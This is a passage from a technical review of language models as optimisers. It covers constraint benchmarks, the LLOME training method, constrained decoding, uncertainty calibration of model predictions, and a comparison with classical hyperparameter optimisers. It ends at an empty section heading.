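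Newer models had similar trouble with different rules. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 planning problems, such as assigning workers to tasks. Each problem stated every rule, and the model had one attempt, without a solver or feedback. The table gives the percentage of valid answers.

| Problem | GPT-5.2-pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean of six models |
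|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 100 | 85 | 90 | 85.0 |
| Vehicle routing | 65 | 80 | 10 | 41.7 |
| Project planning | 5 | 25 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Crew assignment | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| All ten kinds | 65.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 53.9 |

Valid answers averaged between 89% and 96% of the best possible objective value, depending on the model. Tso and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding a valid answer. They add that reaching 90% to 95% of the optimum is often easy once an answer is valid, so these figures don't show that the models optimise well.

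Crew assignment was hard because its rules interact. Any one rule is easy to satisfy, but moving an hour of work to fix one worker's schedule can break the limits on coverage or workload elsewhere. Technical failures also count as invalid answers, and Opus 4.6 had 13. The benchmark measures what models can do unaided, whereas a model with access to code could use a solver for many of these problems.

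### Training the model during the search

To improve on direct prompting, Chen, Stanton and colleagues used LLOME (Language Model Optimization with Margin Expectation), which updates the model's weights using new scores. The model is given only sequences and their scores, and has to learn the transitions and motifs from them.

1. **Starting data.** A genetic algorithm runs for ten rounds and supplies about 10,000 scored sequences.
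2. **Training (the outer loop).** A program pairs sequences with better-scoring ones that differ from them in at most a quarter of their positions. The language model, the open-weight Pythia 2.8B, trains on these pairs and learns to turn the worse sequence into the better one.
3. **Proposing (the inner loop).** The program takes the 200 best sequences and asks the model to improve each. It gives the model's most likely output back to it as the next input, and repeats this ten times at each of several temperatures. With the published settings, this can produce up to 122,000 sequences without a single evaluation.
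4. **Selection.** The program keeps 2,000 sequences, chosen by how likely the model considers them, although this likelihood is only a moderately good guide to the score.
5. **Evaluation.** The program scores the 2,000 sequences, adds them to the data and returns to step 2, for up to ten rounds.

A full search therefore takes about 30,000 evaluations. That is practical for a test function, but far beyond the budget of most laboratories.

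The paper's descriptions of step 4 also differ somewhat. In the main text, the program ranks sequences by likelihood without using the objective, but in the pseudocode it separates valid from invalid sequences and limits the share of invalid ones before any scoring. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, LLOME got some information about validity without the evaluations this would normally require.

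### The margin reward

The training objective rewards improvement over the input sequence x, not a high score as such. For an output y, the margin reward is

r(x, y) = f(y) − f(x) if f(y) > f(x), and 0 otherwise.

In the small example, turning AAAACCCC (1/4) into AAADBBBB (1/2) earns 1/4, and turning it into AAADBBBC earns 3/4. Turning AAADBBBB back into AAAACCCC earns 0 rather than −1/4 because the reward is clipped at zero.

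Clipping is necessary because of how the method turns rewards into probabilities. The ideal model would choose outputs with probability

π*(y | x) ∝ exp(β × r(x, y)),

where β sets how strongly it prefers larger rewards. Without clipping, the right-hand side would be exp(β × f(y)) ÷ exp(β × f(x)). The divisor is the same for every possible output, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The ideal model would then choose outputs in exactly the same way whatever sequence it received, and would never learn to improve a particular one.

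With clipping, an output's reward depends on the input's score. Suppose one output scores 1/2 and another 1/4. The first earns the larger reward if the input scores 0, but both earn 0 if the input already scores 1/2, because neither improves on it.

The full objective, called MargE, also discourages the model from drifting too far from its earlier version:

loss = KL(π_θ ‖ π*) + λ × KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

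Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the version from before this round of training, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term moves the model towards high rewards. The second penalises it when outputs that were likely under the earlier version become unlikely, which helps to keep its proposals varied. The search did worse with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method that lacks this balance and favours a single best output. It improved for a while and then stopped short of the optimum.

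The margin reward does not always favour valid sequences over invalid ones, because Chen, Stanton and colleagues score invalid sequences 0 during training to avoid infinite rewards. A valid sequence that lacks a motif also scores 0, so the model gets no reward for fixing a banned transition unless every motif is at least partly present. *Generative Bayesian Optimization* (2025), which tests other sequence generators on Ehrlich functions, distinguishes the two cases by scoring invalid sequences −1.

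### LLOME against LaMBO-2 and a genetic algorithm

The main competitor was LaMBO-2, an optimiser built for protein design that researchers have tested on antibodies in the laboratory. It uses a diffusion model, which corrupts part of a sequence and restores it in small steps. Two other parts of the network predict the sequence's score and whether it is valid, and these predictions guide the restoration. The version in this comparison had 314,000 parameters and no prior training, while Pythia has 2.8 billion parameters, about 9,000 times as many.

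LaMBO-2 and LLOME started from the same genetic-algorithm data and scored 2,000 designs per round. The second and third functions have four motifs of four symbols each, and the fourth has eight motifs of eight symbols each.

| Function | Alphabet | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, easy | 8 | 128 | All methods did about equally well and solved it quickly |
| f₂, medium | 32 | 32 | LLOME with MargE did best; LaMBO-2 also found the optimum |
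| f₃, medium | 32 | 128 | LaMBO-2 did best |
| f₄, hard | 32 | 128 | No method made much progress |

Training clearly helped. A language model that was given no rules learned to solve f₂, which prompted models had mostly failed to solve despite being given all the rules. But the trained model was not better overall than LaMBO-2, the specialised model. Each did better on one medium function, and LaMBO-2 needed far less computation.

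The win on f₂ also calls for caution, because the researchers tuned all methods on that function and reused the settings on the other three. They argue that LaMBO-2 needs separate tuning for each function, whereas LLOME does not. Yet LaMBO-2 won on f₃ with settings chosen for f₂, which suggests that its settings can transfer at least sometimes.

A further LLOME experiment replaced Pythia with an initially untrained language model of only 226,000 parameters. The small model kept pace with Pythia and LaMBO-2 on f₂ for about 22,000 evaluations, then stopped improving. Pythia's size and knowledge of language therefore made little difference to LLOME's performance for most of the search. The small model's plateau may reflect its unstable training as well as its limited capacity.

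### Larger edits are less often valid

LaMBO-2 produced the highest share of valid designs on f₂. The share for LLOME with MargE fell at first, then rose as the model learned the rules. Validity also depended on how much of the sequence the trained model changed. When it changed more than 30% of the positions, fewer than 20% of its outputs were valid.

Changing 30% of a 32-symbol sequence means changing about ten positions. If each change independently risked making the design invalid, a 20% chance of the design staying valid after ten changes would correspond to about 85% per change. A model can therefore be fairly reliable at single edits and still produce invalid designs most of the time when it makes many edits at once.

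Part of the decline arises because the training pairs never differed in more than 25% of their positions, so the model wasn't trained on larger edits. The experiment can't separate this effect from the greater risk of making many changes at once.

Genetic algorithms, which involve no training, face the same trade-off. When Stanton and colleagues tuned one on a function whose inputs are 256 symbols long, the best settings raised the mutation rate from about one symbol per sequence to nearly four. The search did better on most runs, even though most of its evaluations then went to invalid designs. Allowing only tiny edits to keep every proposal valid could therefore make the search worse.

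### Why preference training failed

The researchers also ran LLOME with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO did not increase the share of valid designs, however many scores the model received. Some runs ended early because the model no longer produced enough different sequences to start another round.

DPO's loss depends on how much more likely the better sequence is than the worse one, relative to an earlier version of the model. The loss can therefore improve even if the better sequence becomes less likely. Suppose the model gives each of two sequences a probability of 0.010, and training lowers the better one to 0.005 and the worse one to 0.0005. The loss has improved because the better sequence is now ten times as likely as the worse one. But the 0.0145 of probability they lost between them has gone to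 other sequences.

Some of those other outputs may be good answers in a chatbot, but nearly all sequences are invalid in an Ehrlich function. Chen, Stanton and colleagues found that the likelihoods of both better and worse sequences fell throughout training while the share of invalid outputs rose. They conclude that DPO probably moved probability to invalid sequences. DPO also ignores how much better one sequence is than another, whereas MargE uses this difference.

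Plain supervised training on the better sequence in each pair avoided this collapse and increased both validity and variety, although it did not match MargE near the optimum. The collapse therefore came from DPO and does not show that training in general is unsuitable for problems with hard rules.

### Discarding invalid designs

A remedy is a pure filter if it removes invalid designs without changing the model's preferences among valid ones. Resampling until an output is valid is a pure filter. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that the accepted outputs follow the model's own distribution over valid outputs, but that there is no limit on how many attempts this takes. The average is five attempts if 20% of outputs are valid, and a thousand if one in a thousand is.

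Showing the model its invalid design and asking for a correction helps more, because the model has new information and may move to a different part of the space. In the benchmark of optimising agents by Chen, Tan and colleagues, which includes molecular design, a program checks each proposal and returns invalid ones for revision without counting them against the evaluation budget. That is reasonable when checking takes little compute, but a model's score then doesn't show how many invalid designs it proposed.

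Both approaches need a fast and reliable checker. Software can test a molecule's notation or a program's syntax in milliseconds. But no formula reliably predicts whether cells can produce a new protein, and a training run may exhaust a graphics card's memory only after it has started. In such cases, checking a design requires running the evaluation that the checker was supposed to avoid.

### Making invalid output impossible

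Constrained decoding blocks invalid output while the model is writing. At each step, a program removes every token that would break the rules and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Every finished design is then valid, but the method also changes which valid designs the model tends to produce.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a rule requires exactly one 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100, so each should have probability 1/3. The program allows either first digit, because both can lead to a valid string. Half of all outputs therefore start with 1, and the rule forces them all to become 100. That string gets probability 1/2, and the other two get 1/4 each.

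The distortion can be much larger. In a five-digit example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a string that starts with 0 has to continue with zeros, while a string that starts with 1 can continue in 16 ways. The string 00000 should therefore be one in 17 outputs, but it is half of them. An optimiser that sampled this way would keep proposing the same design. Methods that estimate how many valid endings remain after each token can reduce the bias, but they need more computation.

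A second danger is an incomplete checker. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studied TypeScript programs written with a checker that accepted only part of the language. The checker forced the models away from code they would normally write and towards code to which they assigned very low probability, and fewer of the resulting programs worked correctly.

For an Ehrlich function with a known transition table, blocking banned transitions would be easy. Every symbol may follow itself, so the model would always have a valid next symbol. Blocking them would guarantee validity but would not help complete the motifs, and it is not possible in a black-box search, where the model has to discover which transitions are banned.

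Another way to prevent invalid output is to change the notation. In SELFIES, an alternative to SMILES, every string of permitted symbols describes a valid molecule. *BioMatrix* (2026) trained models with both notations and found that 99.5% to 99.9% of generated molecules were valid with SELFIES, compared with 95.1% to 99.4% with SMILES. The few failures with SELFIES came from models that did not write proper SELFIES strings.

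Guaranteeing validity with SELFIES also has drawbacks. *BioMatrix* found SMILES better for tasks that depend on recognising a molecule's structure in the text. *ChemFixer* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained on SELFIES learned a biased picture of the possible molecules and generalised less well. Validity rates for SMILES are now 95% or more, so it may be better to use SMILES and discard the occasional invalid molecule.

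### Repairing designs and limiting edits

A program can also repair an invalid design instead of discarding it. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) reads a broken SMILES string with a tolerant parser, then converts the result to SELFIES and back, which always yields a valid molecule. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a model's invalid solution to a classical algorithm as a starting point, which works well when the solution is nearly right. But a repair may remove the feature that made the design promising. It also changes the design, so the history should record the repaired version with its score, or the model will learn from a score that belongs to a different design.

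Limiting the size of edits reduces the risk of invalid designs. LaMBO-2 lets a user set the number of positions to change, and LLOME's training pairs impose a softer limit. Such limits are simple and need no checker, but they make it hard to reach a better design that is several changes away. They would also reinforce prompted models' tendency to search greedily, which already appears in numerical searches.

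*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits likelihood instead of edit size. The method starts with a safe model, whose rate of invalid designs is acceptable, and a second model optimised for high scores. It uses the second model's proposals but limits how much more likely they can become than they were under the safe model. Data from the safe model determine how loose this limit can be while keeping the expected rate of invalid designs below a level the user chooses.

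A moderate limit could improve the search on f₂, the function that LLOME solved, because fewer evaluations went to invalid designs. A strict limit keeps the search close to what the safe model already does. The trade-off between safety and exploration remains, but Prinster and colleagues let the user set it as an acceptable failure rate, which is easier to judge than a number of edits.

### How far training can go

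When the rules are known and solved examples are plentiful, training can remove most invalid output. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on seven types of planning problem. The model first learned to copy solutions from specialised solvers, up to 500,000 for each type. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for satisfying each rule and for solution quality. After training, a program sampled eight answers to each problem and kept the best valid one. The table gives the percentage of problems with a valid answer.

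| Problem | GPT-4o, prompted | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning | Best of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orienteering | 59 | 54 | 92 | 100 |
| Vehicle routing | 15 | 59 | 80 | 100 |
| Independent set | 8 | 80 | 83 | 94 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the orienteering problem, the goal is to visit places with the highest total value without exceeding a distance limit. A model trained to copy good solutions gave slightly fewer valid answers than GPT-4o. Most of its invalid routes were only a little too long. A good route uses nearly all the permitted distance, so a small copying error is enough to exceed the limit. Reinforcement learning taught the model to leave a margin below the limit.

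The final rise to 100% comes from the last step, which filters the output by choosing among eight answers. Filtering works well here because training has made valid answers common enough that a few samples suffice. But this success depended on solvers that could already produce hundreds of thousands of good solutions. The result shows that a language model can learn hard rules, but leaves open whether it can find good designs where no solver exists.

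For new black-box problems, a more realistic option is to teach a generator which designs are valid before the search begins. *Active Flow Matching* (2026) first trains its generator on 5,000 valid sequences without any scores. *Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) does the same with valid sequences of length 128, then searches an Ehrlich function of length 256. After 64 initial evaluations, a Gaussian process picks batches of eight from 128 proposals. Neither generator is a general-purpose language model, but the approach separates learning which designs are valid from learning which score well, while LLOME has to learn both from the same scores. The approach needs a collection of valid designs, which biologists have in databases of natural proteins but which would not exist for an entirely new kind of design.

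## Can the model tell which of its own proposals are good?

A language model can write thousands of valid designs in the time it takes to test one. To choose among them, an optimiser needs a prediction of each design's score and an estimate of how far off that prediction could be. This uncertainty estimate affects which design to test, when to explore and when to stop, so a badly calibrated optimiser can waste tests even if its predictions are accurate.

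### What overconfidence does to a search

Suppose the best score so far is 0.80, and an upper-confidence rule selects the next design to test by the highest μ + 2σ, where μ is the predicted score and σ is its uncertainty. The table shows which design the rule selects when the uncertainties are accurate and when they are a quarter of the right size.

| Uncertainties | Safe design (μ = 0.80) | Uncertain design (μ = 0.74) | Design tested |
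|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.80 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.84 | 0.74 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.90 | Uncertain |
| Overconfident | 0.80 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.81 | 0.74 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.78 | Safe |

The predicted scores are the same in both rows. The choice switches once the reported uncertainties fall below half their accurate size.

Overconfidence can also end a search too early. If b is the best score so far and z = (μ − b) ÷ σ, the expected improvement of a design is

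EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below z. For the uncertain design, EI is 0.0105 with the accurate uncertainty and 0.0000076 with the overconfident one, about 1,400 times less. A program that stops when the expected gain no longer justifies another test could therefore stop with a promising design untested.

If every uncertainty is too small by the same factor, a larger multiplier corrects the problem. Multiplying σ by 8 instead of 2 restores the original totals of 0.84 and 0.90. But no multiplier helps if the model is most confident about the designs whose scores it predicts least accurately.

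### Three signals of confidence

An optimiser can get a measure of confidence from a language model in three ways.

- **Output probability.** The model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the likelihood of the whole output. This measures how predictable the text is, so a design may have a high likelihood because it is common rather than because it is good.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a rating, or a range such as "between 0.78 and 0.84". Any model can do this, but the range is generated text and may have little to do with the model's actual errors.
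- **Sample spread.** A program asks the same question several times. Answers of 0.78, 0.81 and 0.84 have a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.03. This takes extra model calls, and a model that makes the same mistake every time has a spread of zero.

These signals can disagree. In *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026), models that predicted a whole list of values in one reply could give each value a high probability and still produce different lists across runs.

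*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) estimates the spread with less compute. It trains small predictors on a model's internal activations, and these predictors recover both the predicted number and its uncertainty without repeated sampling. The method requires access to the model's internals and new training for each model. The predictors also learn to reproduce the model's spread, so they would carry over any overconfidence in it.

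### Likelihood as a guide to good sequences

LLOME, which trains a language model during the search, uses the model's output probability to choose which sequences to score. Chen, Stanton and colleagues compared selecting sequences by this probability with selecting them by their true scores. Selection by probability often found high-scoring sequences but missed the best ones.

With either supervised training or MargE (LLOME's own training objective), the model generally assigned higher likelihoods to sequences with lower regret. Above a likelihood of 0.7, however, reward fell as likelihood rose, so the most likely outputs were not the best ones to test.

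Chen, Stanton and colleagues suspect that calibration gets worse as outputs move away from the training data, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, this is a serious problem for an optimiser, which has to find designs better than those it has seen. Copying may also contribute to poor calibration. The reward measures improvement over the input sequence, so a near-copy of the input could be easy to predict but earn almost no reward.

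The order of training also mattered. One round of supervised training followed by nine of MargE gave the best match between likelihood and regret, and was the only mixed schedule that found the optimum. This comparison used a single test function, so it doesn't show that better calibration caused the success. Good ranking is not enough on its own. With DPO, likelihood fell steadily as regret rose, as it should, but the model produced the fewest sequences with regrets outside the range of its training data.

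### LLAMBO's surrogate

*Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Astorga and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLAMBO, which tunes hyperparameters using GPT-3.5 in place of the usual surrogate model. LLAMBO estimates the uncertainty of each prediction from the spread of GPT-3.5's sampled predictions.

1. The program writes past configurations and their scores as text, such as "max_depth is 15, min_samples_split is 0.5, accuracy is 0.9".
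2. The prompt names a target score, and the model proposes several configurations that might reach it.
3. For each proposal, the program asks the model to predict the score several times, shuffling the order of the past examples each time.
4. The mean of the answers becomes μ and their standard deviation becomes σ.
5. The program tests the proposal with the highest expected improvement.

Liu, Astorga and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as a surrogate by giving it 5, 10, 20 or 30 scored configurations and asking it to predict the scores of 20 others. They compared it with a Gaussian process and with the random-forest surrogate that SMAC uses. GPT-3.5's predictions were the most accurate for every number of examples, and its lead was largest when there were few.

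LLAMBO's uncertainty estimates were less reliable. If errors follow a normal distribution, the true score should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time. The Gaussian process came closest to this target, even with few examples, while LLAMBO approached similar coverage only as the number of examples grew. Without shuffling, the model was overconfident and its predictions were less accurate.

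Shuffling the examples works, but Liu, Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that it has no basis in probability theory. Part of the resulting spread in predictions comes from the model's sensitivity to the order of the examples, which is unrelated to the objective. Hiding the task description and hyperparameter names worsened both predictions and calibration, so the surrogate also depends on prior knowledge.

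Chen, Ling and colleagues kept LLAMBO's surrogate in their 2026 system, FGSS-BO. The code they inherited sets a minimum standard deviation of 0.00001, so if all the sampled predictions agree, the formula treats the result as almost certain, even when the model has seen nothing similar.

### Uncertainty in the right places

Lei and Cooper tested whether models are more uncertain where the data leave more room for doubt. They gave models a few points from a simple curve and asked for its value elsewhere. Many curves of the same type can pass through two points. Where those curves nearly coincide, a surrogate should be fairly certain, and where they spread apart it should not. Their measure is

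alignment = rank correlation between u(x) and v(x),

where u(x) is the model's uncertainty at x and v(x) is the variance at x among the curves that fit the data. An alignment of 1 means that the uncertainties are in exactly the right order, whatever their size.

With a neutral prompt, alignment was often weak or negative. It improved when the model predicted one value per call and the prompt included a warning that many functions could fit so few points. The warning helped much less when the model predicted all the values in one reply. An irrelevant warning about descriptions of food, used as a control, left the predictions close to those from the neutral prompt.

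The order of the data also affected the models' confidence. As points arrived one at a time, confidence fell and then recovered, and it reached its minimum earlier or later depending on which points came first. A Gaussian process with fixed settings reaches the same final state in any order.

These differences affected optimisation. On the Branin function, using GPT-4o's predictions led to lower regret than using a Gaussian process. The advantage disappeared when the researchers moved the optima from their usual places, although the warning helped there. In a hyperparameter task, predicting one value per call reduced regret fastest at first, but SMAC finished with the lowest regret. Lei and Cooper asked for answers without written reasoning, so models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

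### Stated confidence

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested the ranges that several language models gave in answer to estimation questions. Ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time contained it only 65% of the time on average. If the errors were normally distributed, the stated uncertainties would be about 36% of the right size, which is small enough to change the choice between the safe and uncertain designs above.

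Models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy in *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 405 questions about the results of physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. The models also rated their confidence and whether each result was predictable without running the experiment. Their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever ratings they gave.

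The experts were much better than the models at judging which questions they could answer correctly. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were also more accurate on questions the experts rated as predictable, but the models' own ratings didn't identify these easier questions. Giving the models background knowledge chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points and left their confidence roughly unchanged.

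### Forecasts from current models

Newer models have useful judgement about machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (October 2026) had three models propose and carry out changes to solutions for eight past Kaggle competitions, in which people compete to build the most accurate predictor. The researchers asked for improvements in half of the cases and for plausible but harmful changes in the other half. Five models then predicted the new score from the code and the proposed change.

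The table covers 269 changes. One unit is the standard deviation of the actual changes on the same task. R² is the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common. We calculated the last column by dividing R² by the slope in the column before it.

| Model | R² | Correct direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
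| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Under a simple statistical model, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would improve on the average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea would. For Kimi K3's top choice, the figure would be 36%.

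An optimiser has to start from a model's prediction and estimate the actual change. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one unit, the actual change was about 0.8 on average, so the optimiser should shrink the forecast slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, which is true if we start from the actual change instead. When that was two units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. But imperfect forecasts usually look too small when we compare them this way, because part of any large change is unpredictable, so this result is not a reason to enlarge them.

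The models also misjudged some of their own ideas. When asked for a change that would improve the score, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. GPT-6 Astra proposed much stronger regularisation for a dog-breed classifier as a harmful change, but the change improved the score by a full unit. Opus 5.5 had predicted that it would worsen the score by 1.29 units. Favouritism doesn't explain such errors, because models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

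The researchers ran each change only once, so the measured outcomes are noisy. Forecast accuracy also varied widely by task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. Including deliberately harmful ideas probably also made forecasting easier than it would be in a real search, where all the proposals are meant to help and their outcomes may be closer together.

Language models predict the results of experiments better when given records of past ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes to how AI models are trained or run. Across five settings, the average rank correlation between predictions and results rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them. Two simple statistical methods given the same records reached 0.56 and 0.60.

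Better forecasts led to better choices on average, but not always. When Opus 5 selected three of 16 candidates, the records reduced the gap to the best candidate by an average of 58%. In the task of making a model run faster, the records cut Opus 5's average prediction error from 13.2 to 1.3 tokens per second, but a method that averages the most similar past experiments still chose better candidates than Opus 5 did.

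In one of the settings, Wang and colleagues also compared 13 models, and the weakest model with records ranked changes better than the strongest without them. Reasoning at maximum rather than low effort raised Opus 5's correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to 0.89 even at low effort. In both this study and the one by Bansal and colleagues, the models were asked for a single number without an uncertainty, so the results show that current models can help choose promising experiments, but not that they can identify where exploration would be most valuable.

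### Correcting the uncertainty

One remedy is to adjust the model's stated ranges using cases with known answers. Epstein and colleagues did this with conformal prediction, which calculates how much wider the ranges must be to contain the true answer at the intended rate, then applies that correction to new questions. This raised the share of ranges containing the true answer from 65% to the intended 99%. It also cut the Winkler score, which penalises both wide ranges and missed answers, by 54%.

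An optimiser could do the same with scored designs that it keeps out of the prompt. But standard conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and a search is meant to find unusual designs. Zeng and Luo encountered a similar problem in their protein experiments. The correction also uses up scored designs, which are scarce when the budget is small.

Training can directly improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model's sampled answers vary and convert this into calibrated probabilities. They then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to state those probabilities itself. The trained models were better calibrated than the baselines, including on new kinds of task, and no longer needed repeated sampling to estimate their uncertainty.

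Another approach leaves the uncertainty to a statistical model. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (2025) keeps the language model as the surrogate but adds a final layer that outputs a distribution instead of a single number. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) combines the language model with a Gaussian process:

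y(x) = ρ₁ × d(x) + ρ₂ × m(x) + δ(x).

Here d(x) is a prediction from easily obtained data, such as a rough simulation, m(x) is the language model's prediction, and δ(x) is a Gaussian process that models the remaining error. The program fits the weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ to real scores. If the language model's predictions are uninformative, ρ₂ can fall to about zero, and if they consistently run opposite to the real scores, it can become negative.

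The correction is easier to see without the low-fidelity data and with ρ₂ set to 1. If the language model predicted 0.80 and 0.70 for two designs that scored 0.74 and 0.64, both predictions were 0.06 too high. The Gaussian process would then lower a prediction of 0.85 for a very similar design to about 0.79. The correction would fade and the uncertainty would grow for designs further from the tested ones. *Evidence-Gated LLM Priors for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also subtracts the language model's predictions from the scores and fits Gaussian processes to the differences.

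A program can also let the language model propose designs and use a Gaussian process to decide whether to accept them. *LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this and proves that, for common kinds of Gaussian process, the average regret per evaluation shrinks towards zero however bad the language model's proposals are. In simulations, it made existing language-model optimisers more reliable and did better than classical Bayesian optimisation. The guarantee applies to long searches, so a laboratory that can run only 20 tests could still waste several on bad proposals.

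## How do language models compare with standard algorithms at tuning a training run?

Tuning a training run should suit language models, because engineers have published a great deal about sensible learning rates and batch sizes. Early results were encouraging. *AgentHPO* (Liu, Gao and Li, 2025) describes an agent that reads a task description, runs experiments and revises the hyperparameters after each one. On 12 machine-learning tasks, the agent matched the best human trials and often beat them. But a classical optimiser might have matched those trials too, with almost no computing overhead, so a more useful test gives the agent and the optimiser the same budget.

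*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. The task comes from autoresearch, a repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model of about 50 million parameters, runs the code, and keeps the changes that help.

### Nine methods and 14 settings

Each trial trained the small model for five minutes on one graphics processor, with memory capped at 80 GB. Each method had three runs with different random seeds, and each run had 24 hours of training time, enough for 288 full trials. Trials that ran out of memory crashed within 30 seconds, so methods with frequent crashes ran more trials.

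A program extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's training script by collecting its top-level constants. They included the number of layers, two batch sizes, four learning rates and the pattern of short-range and long-range attention. Ferreira and colleagues set the allowed ranges by hand, which gave every method some human knowledge. All searches started from Karpathy's configuration.

The objective was validation bits per byte, which measures how well the small model predicts text that it was not trained on:

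bits per byte = sum of −log₂ p(token) over the text ÷ number of bytes in the text.

Here p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model needs an average of 4.4 bits per token, and tokens average 4.5 bytes, it scores about 0.978. Lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Karpathy's configuration scored about 0.991. At 4.5 bytes per token, lowering that to 0.977 would make the correct token about 4% more probable on average.

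Four of the nine methods were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC. Four others relied on a language model. Two of these were versions of LLAMBO. In the third, the model saw past trials and returned new values for the 14 settings. Ferreira and colleagues call this method an agent, although it amounts to direct prompting. In the fourth, the model rewrote the training script and was not restricted to the 14 settings. The ninth method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

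The main language model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the best scores from the three runs. The last column shows how widely each method searched. It is an average over the numerical settings, each scaled so that its allowed range runs from 0 to 1, of the setting's standard deviation across successful trials.

| Method | Mean best score | Standard deviation | Out of memory | Width of search |
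|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% | 0.196 |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% | 0.238 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% | 0.158 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% | 0.273 |
| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% | 0.252 |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% | 0.251 |
| 14-setting agent | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% | 0.035 |
| Code editing, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% | – |
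| Code editing, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% | – |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% | 0.115 |
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% | 0.138 |

Within the 14 settings, the classical methods that learn from scores clearly beat the methods that relied on Qwen. TPE's lead over the 14-setting agent was about seven times the standard deviation across TPE's runs. LLAMBO did about as well as random search, and the 14-setting agent barely improved on its starting configuration.

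The comparison between TPE and code editing with Opus 4.6 is much less clear. TPE's lead is 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard deviation between runs of either method. Ferreira and colleagues write that Opus falls short of TPE, but three runs of each are too few to rank methods this close. They are also too few to rank TPE above CMA-ES with any confidence, since the CMA-ES runs ranged from 0.9741 at best to 0.9829 at worst.

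### Crashing too often

A configuration runs out of memory and crashes when several settings, such as the number of layers and the batch size, are too large together. The program recorded each crash as a score of 100, a hundred times worse than any real result. TPE and CMA-ES soon moved away from the configurations that crashed, but LLAMBO kept proposing them about as often as random search did.

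Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign that small and mid-sized language models lose track of the earlier results of a search. The Optuna version of LLAMBO crashed in 61% of trials, but this is weaker evidence because that version hides failed trials from Qwen, which therefore could not learn from them. The original design does show the model its failed trials, and it still crashed in 48% of trials.

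Crashes also wasted little time in this experiment. Random search completed about 250 trials per run despite its 56% failure rate, compared with about 280 for TPE, so lost training time explains little of the difference in their scores. The same failure rate would waste far more time on a shared cluster, where a job may wait for hours before it crashes.

### Searching too little

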